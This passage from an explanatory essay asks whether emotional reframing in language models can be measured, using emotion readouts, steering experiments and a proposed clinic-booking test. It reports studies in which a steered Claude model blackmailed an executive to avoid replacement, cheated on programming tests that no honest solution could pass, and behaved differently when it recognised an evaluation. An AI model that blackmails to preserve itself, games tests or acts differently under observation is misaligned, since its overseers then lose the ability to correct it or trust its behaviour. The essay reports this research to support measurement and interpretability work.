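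Ratings don't always stay lower after reappraisal. *Regulating the blink* found that people's earlier reappraisals still affected their ratings when they saw unpleasant pictures again, but it describes another study that found no such effect after 30 minutes. Unpleasant pictures can still provoke negative feelings on a second viewing, so ratings could show a lasting benefit. In *Weathering the storm of emotions*, people who had simply looked at unpleasant pictures the first time rated their negative feelings at 4.42 when they saw them again, compared with 1.16 for neutral pictures.

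Lasting effects may also be weaker in the people who need them most. *Bottom-Up and Cognitive Top-Down Emotion Regulation* describes a 2010 experiment in which healthy people still had lower amygdala activity 15 minutes after regulating their emotions, while patients with major depression did not. If Denny and colleagues are right about repetition, these patients may need to work through the same thought many times, as they do in cognitive therapy, before it stops upsetting them.

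## Which of these measurements could test reframing in an AI system?

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. If a user asks one for a more positive view of a failed project, it will write something encouraging. The model may now evaluate the failure differently or only describe it differently.

Researchers can therefore test whether a reframe changes how the system evaluates a situation and what it does as a result, or changes only the wording. When the woman with the phone decides that her friend is busy, she also behaves differently the next day. Researchers can look for effects of that kind in a program without settling whether it feels anything. Finding them would mean that reframing plays a similar role in the program and in people, but not that the program feels relief. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026)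 make the same distinction in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They describe a model as having "functional emotions" when its internal representation of an emotion leads it to behave as a person with that emotion might, and they stress that this doesn't imply subjective experience.

### What a usable signature needs

A human measurement is useful here if it meets three conditions. It has to change reliably when people reappraise, because otherwise researchers have nothing to compare the system with. It has to distinguish reappraisal from expressive suppression, cognitive load and demand effects. Finally, it can't require a body or a brain.

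Demand effects may be a bigger problem with language models than with people, because developers train models to do what users ask. A cooperative model told to feel less worried will write a lower worry rating even if the reframing changed nothing else.

The best-known physical measurements of reappraisal make poor benchmarks for a language model, which has no amygdala, prefrontal cortex or heart. They are also unreliable signs of reappraisal in people. When people reappraise, amygdala activity doesn't consistently fall and heart rate hardly changes. Prefrontal activity also rises when people merely name a feeling, and the LPP can shrink whether people try to feel more or less.

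A researcher could look for a proxy, such as how much text a model generates while working towards an answer. But any extra task could increase that amount, so it would not distinguish reframing from added load. The LPP seems to have the same problem.

Five other candidates depend less on anatomy. The table splits the last of them into two rows because the evidence differs.

| Candidate signature | Evidence in people | What it helps to rule out |
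|---|---|---|
| The measure rises when someone reframes an event as worse and falls when they reframe it as milder | Well supported for ratings and frowning | Load, distraction |
| Appraisals change, and this accounts for the change in emotion | Partly supported. The two change together, but cause and effect is only a reasonable prediction | Suppression, distraction |
| The effect spreads to outcomes the instruction never mentions | Partly supported for mood, only a reasonable prediction for later choices | Demand, suppression |
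| The effect lasts once the instruction is gone | Mixed results, so a reasonable prediction | Load, demand |
| Implausible reframes work less well | Some support, from reframes that did or didn't fit people's beliefs | Demand |
| Reframing works less well on intense emotions | Only a reasonable prediction. People choose it less often then, which is a different finding | Demand |

Of these effects, only the change in both directions, where reframing can either strengthen or weaken an emotion, is well supported in people. It is also the easiest for a language model to imitate, since a model can write a rating of 8 as easily as a 2. The effect is stronger evidence when researchers find it in something other than a rating, as they did with frowning in people.

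Implausible reframes help test whether a model's ratings depend on how believable the reframe is or only on the instruction to reframe. Suppose a model reads that a clinic's appointments have vanished from the calendar, and then that all the patients recovered overnight. If its worry rating falls as much as it would after a believable explanation, the drop probably reflects the instruction.

### Reading and steering emotions inside a model

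A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and represents each token as a long list of numbers at every layer. Researchers have found directions in this space of numbers that correspond to emotions. If h is the list for one token and v is the direction for fear, the product h · v is an internal readout of how strongly the model is representing fear at that point. Researchers can also steer the model by replacing h with h + cv, where c sets the strength, and observe how its behaviour changes.

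Sofroniew and colleagues work at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. To find the directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had it write roughly 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral text.

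The resulting readouts depend on the meaning of a situation as well as its emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and wants help getting more. The readout for "terrified" was higher when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, though the rest of the cheerful message was the same. This resembles an appraisal because the danger depends on what the dose means for the user.

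Steering changed what the model did. In a test scenario, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant. It learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% with moderate steering towards "desperate", and in none with equally strong steering towards "calm". In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one of these tasks, a steered model cheated although nothing it wrote looked desperate, so an emotion representation can change a model's choices without showing in its wording.

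Steering the model towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and steering it towards "calm" made it more willing to go along with users' unlikely claims. Such choices therefore don't follow a single scale from good mood to bad, so researchers testing reframing have to predict how a particular emotion will affect a particular choice.

Models other than Claude also have emotion directions. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found a shared emotional structure in several open models, which anyone can download and examine. They derived it from artificial sentences, then recovered it in eight collections of human-written text in five languages, including tweets, German plays and Hindi short stories. They could also change which emotion a model detected in a text while preserving the meaning.

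These readouts are limited as a test of reframing because they mostly reflect the emotion most relevant to the next few words, and they respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as those of the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it. It identified hidden emotions 76% of the time in their own test dialogues, compared with about 7% for guessing among 15 emotions. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

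In the human studies, the brain decoder for negative affect closely tracked people's distress while they looked at pictures, but its output rose slightly when they reappraised the pictures and reported feeling better. In an AI system, a readout built from emotional stories could fail in the same way on reframed situations, so researchers need to test it on such situations before relying on it.

### Changing an appraisal directly

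Researchers can try to alter one appraisal in a language model while leaving everything else unchanged. They can't do this in a person, which is why mediation studies of therapy leave cause and effect uncertain.

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) traces two appraisals, superiority and relevance, that contribute to a complex emotion. In every model it examined, relevance gained weight relative to superiority from the middle layers onwards, and manipulating the two appraisals gave results consistent with this. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) cites another experiment in which changing a model's appraisal representations changed the emotion it inferred.

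A simpler method is to change the reasoning that a model reads. *CAREBench* (2026) uses situations that the person involved and an outside observer appraised in opposite ways. It replaces the person's explanation with the observer's and checks whether the model's predicted appraisals and emotions change as the human ratings do. A match would suggest that the model uses the appraisal rather than just associating the situation with an emotion word, though it wouldn't prove causal reasoning. The method tests only how well a model predicts someone else's emotion, which it could do perfectly without any change in how it handles its own task.

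Some appraisals may have little influence on a given model. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) gave four models stories about two people who could cooperate with or betray each other. The models, which are now dated, matched the emotion predicted by appraisal theory in 52–58% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing. Fairness strongly affected their emotion ratings, but who was responsible had little effect. A reframe such as "it wasn't your friend's fault" might therefore have failed in these models even if they could reframe in other ways.

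### Why a calmer self-report isn't enough

The best-known result about calming a language model comes from Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025). They gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire, which asks people to rate 20 statements such as "I am tense" and gives totals from 20 to 80. GPT-4 scored 30.8 with no other text, 67.8 after accounts of traumatic events such as an accident or an ambush, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the account. Neutral text had little effect, so the drop after the relaxation exercise didn't come merely from adding text.

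The relaxation exercises weren't reappraisals. One described a sunset and another a winter scene, and neither offered a new way to understand the accident or the ambush. Ben-Zion and colleagues also measured only the questionnaire answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a model can answer such questions from associations it learned in training, whatever its internal state. People often associate sunsets with calm in their writing. An earlier study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), also used prompts to raise models' anxiety scores, but it tested for social bias too, so its evidence didn't rest on the questionnaire alone.

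Newer studies compare models' self-reports with readouts of their internal states. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) did this for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models. Each model took part in 100 conversations, and after every reply the researchers asked it to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. Where ratings and readouts were positively and significantly related, readouts taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for readouts taken after it.

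The question itself had changed the readout, typically by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply changed it just as much. Ratings also distinguished poorly between states. A rating tracked the readout for the state it was supposed to describe more closely than any other readout in only 9 of 32 cases. Larger models did no better, but the largest had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which is small by current standards.

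Models can also fail to report a state that affects their behavior. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, steered open models along a direction for pain while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Yet when it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction and in 16–29% under a sadness direction. A simple classifier could also tell pain from sadness almost perfectly from the models' internal activity.

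So neither a calmer report nor an unchanged one shows whether a reframe worked. Ferrara's controls are worth copying. Some runs had no steering, and others used random directions that disrupted the model's output as much as the tested directions did. Another control removed the steering and showed the model only the text it had written while steered, to test whether it was drawing on its internal state or just rereading its own words.

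Choices can also reflect demand effects. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared prompting models to act out an emotion with steering them towards it. The models chose between a certain sum and a gamble, because fear tends to make people more cautious and anger tends to make them take more risks. Even a prompt for mild fear led models to refuse every gamble. Steering towards fear made them more cautious by degrees, and they still took better gambles more often. The paper illustrates the difference with a prompted model whose reasoning would be a textbook demand effect if a person wrote it in a psychology experiment. The model works out that it should gamble, then reasons, "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles".

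### One test, from start to finish

A usable test can combine these lessons. Suppose a language model manages bookings for a clinic. It reads that 40 appointments have vanished from the calendar overnight and that the manager wants to discuss its work at nine. The message is worrying, but like the friend's silence it has several possible explanations. The model then receives one of five instructions, each asking for about 80 words:

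| Condition | Instruction |
|---|---|
| View | Describe the situation and respond naturally |
| Reframe up | Find an interpretation that fits the facts and makes the situation more worrying |
| Reframe down | Find an interpretation that fits the facts and makes the situation less worrying |
| Hide | Respond as you otherwise would, but write so that no reader could tell anything is wrong |
| Unrelated task | Explain how to put a list of suppliers in alphabetical order |

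After the model has answered, every version of the conversation continues with the same neutral sentence, for example that a supplies list is attached. Researchers record the fear readout just before the model's next reply begins, when the model has just read the same words in all five conditions. Sofroniew and colleagues' results support this choice. Emotional context carried over into later sentences even when those sentences were identical, and readouts just before a reply predicted the reply's emotion better than readouts at the end of the user's message (r = 0.87 against 0.59).

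The researchers then make copies of the conversation so that one question can't affect the answer to the next, a problem human experiments can't fully avoid. They ask one copy how worried it is, from 0 to 9. They offer another copy an unrelated choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of a larger prize, and raise the prize until the model takes the gamble. They vary the prize because a single gamble at $150 might produce the same choice in every condition. The main model that Tak and colleagues studied normally switched almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain sum, which here would be at a prize just over $100.

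These invented results show what researchers should expect from a model that reframes and from one that only rewords. The readout is in standard deviations above its level for a harmless version of the message.

| Condition | Reported worry, in both cases | Prize needed: real reframing | Prize needed: mere rewording | Fear readout: real reframing | Fear readout: mere rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
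| View | 6 | $120 | $120 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reframe up | 8 | $135 | $120 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Reframe down | 4 | $105 | $120 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Hide | 2 | $120 | $120 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated task | 6 | $118 | $118 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The worry ratings can't be used to tell whether the model really reframes or only rewords, because they are the same in both cases. If the model only rewords, reframing down lowers the rating but leaves the choice and the readout unchanged, just as hiding does. If the model really reframes, all three measures change, and each moves in opposite directions under the two reframing instructions.

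The subtraction used earlier for the LPP also separates emotion from load here. Half the difference between reframing up and reframing down is (1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4, which estimates the effect of the new interpretation. The average of the two, minus the value for viewing, is (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 − 1.0 = 0, which estimates any effect of simply having to reframe. The unrelated task lowers the readout by 0.1, so writing about something else probably accounts for no more than a quarter of the 0.4 fall after reframing down.

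Before running the five conditions, researchers should check that the measures can detect a change. They can tell some copies of the model that the appointments are back and that the manager wants to thank it. If the fear readout doesn't fall after real good news, researchers can't expect it to fall after a reframe. The worrying message must also produce a higher prize than the harmless version does. If it doesn't, researchers need another outcome, such as cheating on the programming tasks where steering towards "desperate" increased it.

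### Ruling out other explanations

If the readout falls but the prize stays at $120, soothing words may have lowered the readout. Researchers can check by having the model read equally soothing text about a different clinic's calendar. If reframing works, a new interpretation of the missing appointments should lower the readout more than that text does. Ben-Zion and colleagues' experiment with relaxation exercises did not include this comparison, because none of its texts reinterpreted the traumatic event.

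To measure demand effects, researchers can tell half the copies that reframing usually makes no difference. That hint may well change the ratings, but it shouldn't change the prize or the readout if the reframe itself is causing the effect. Researchers also need to consider whether the model recognises the situation as a test, because a model that behaves well for that reason may look like one that has calmed down. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail scenario because the final version showed so much awareness of being evaluated that it never blackmailed anyone.

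The hiding condition is the hardest to interpret. People who hide an emotion often feel a little less of it, so a small fall in the readout wouldn't be surprising. A large fall could mean that hiding weakened the fear representation or that the readout mostly follows expressed emotion. The second explanation is a serious possibility because Sofroniew and colleagues had trouble with hidden emotions. If the fall is large, the choice is a better guide than the readout.

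Psychologists can test whether a reframe lasts by showing someone the same picture a week later, when she has only her memory of the reframe. A language model needs a different test because it usually still has the whole earlier conversation, including the instruction, and if researchers delete the conversation, a model without a separate memory keeps nothing. They could instead delete only the instruction, keep the interpretation the model wrote, add several unrelated exchanges and then mention the missing appointments again. A lower fear readout at that point would show that the interpretation still affects how the model processes the event. The model wouldn't need a lasting inner state to produce this result, because it can look back at its earlier words each time.

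Testing only the clinic message isn't enough, because a single message may have some peculiarity that produces the result. Running the same model on it a thousand times wouldn't help, because every run would share that peculiarity. With 120 different situations, the number of tasks in Ferrara's main experiment, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.26 times the standard deviation of the changes. They should compare each model with itself across the conditions. Comparing readouts between models would repeat the mistake of ranking people by brain signals that have different scales.

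Researchers can then test whether the change in appraisal caused the effect. Suppose reframing down lowers the model's internal score for "this threatens my work" from 5 to 2. They can add 3 back along that score's direction while leaving the reframed text in place. If the fear readout and the prize return to their viewing levels, the change in appraisal was probably responsible. Random changes that disrupt the output equally should not restore those levels. None of the studies described here has combined all these steps.

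### Are people and models too different to compare?

A critic could accept this test and still object that the comparison with humans means little. Human emotions involve a body, last for a while and belong to one person, whereas the emotion directions in Claude change from phrase to phrase and apply equally to the assistant, the user and a character in a story. A completely different process could produce similar results.

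Evidence also suggests that models and people appraise the same events differently. *Too Categorical to be Human* asked 72 people and eight models to imagine everyday situations covering 15 emotions and rate them on 17 appraisal dimensions. The broad arrangement of emotions was similar, but the models rated different examples of the same emotion more alike than people did, separated different emotions more sharply, and agreed with one another more than groups of people did. For example, a model may give much the same ratings to two disappointments, even if a person finds one mostly unfair and the other mostly tiring. If so, a reframe that subtly changes one appraisal in a person could have no effect on a model, or could shift it to a different emotion.

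A test of reframing can compare people with AI systems even if their mechanisms differ, because different mechanisms can perform the same function. The test measures whether the same instructions have the same pattern of effects on evaluation, choice and report in both. *Too Categorical to be Human* similarly compares human and model ratings of identical situations, because human emotion is spread across many brain regions and offers no signal that researchers could match to a model's internal activity. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* also suggests that studying why Claude displays something like emotion could help explain what emotions do for people.

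Language models learn from human writing, which includes people's beliefs about reframing, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the haunted house study, people who only read about the events predicted the pattern of choices seen in the laboratory, but the visitors hadn't followed that pattern. A model could make the same prediction from its training text. So if a model's behavior matches a familiar idea, such as that reframing is harder when emotions are strong, that is weak evidence that it reframes as people do.

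A model may well have learned from human writing that a less threatening explanation goes with bolder choices. Changing the appraisal directly addresses this problem better than any match in ratings. If the model's choices become cautious again when researchers restore only the original appraisal, then those choices depend on how the model evaluates the event, wherever it learned to evaluate events that way.
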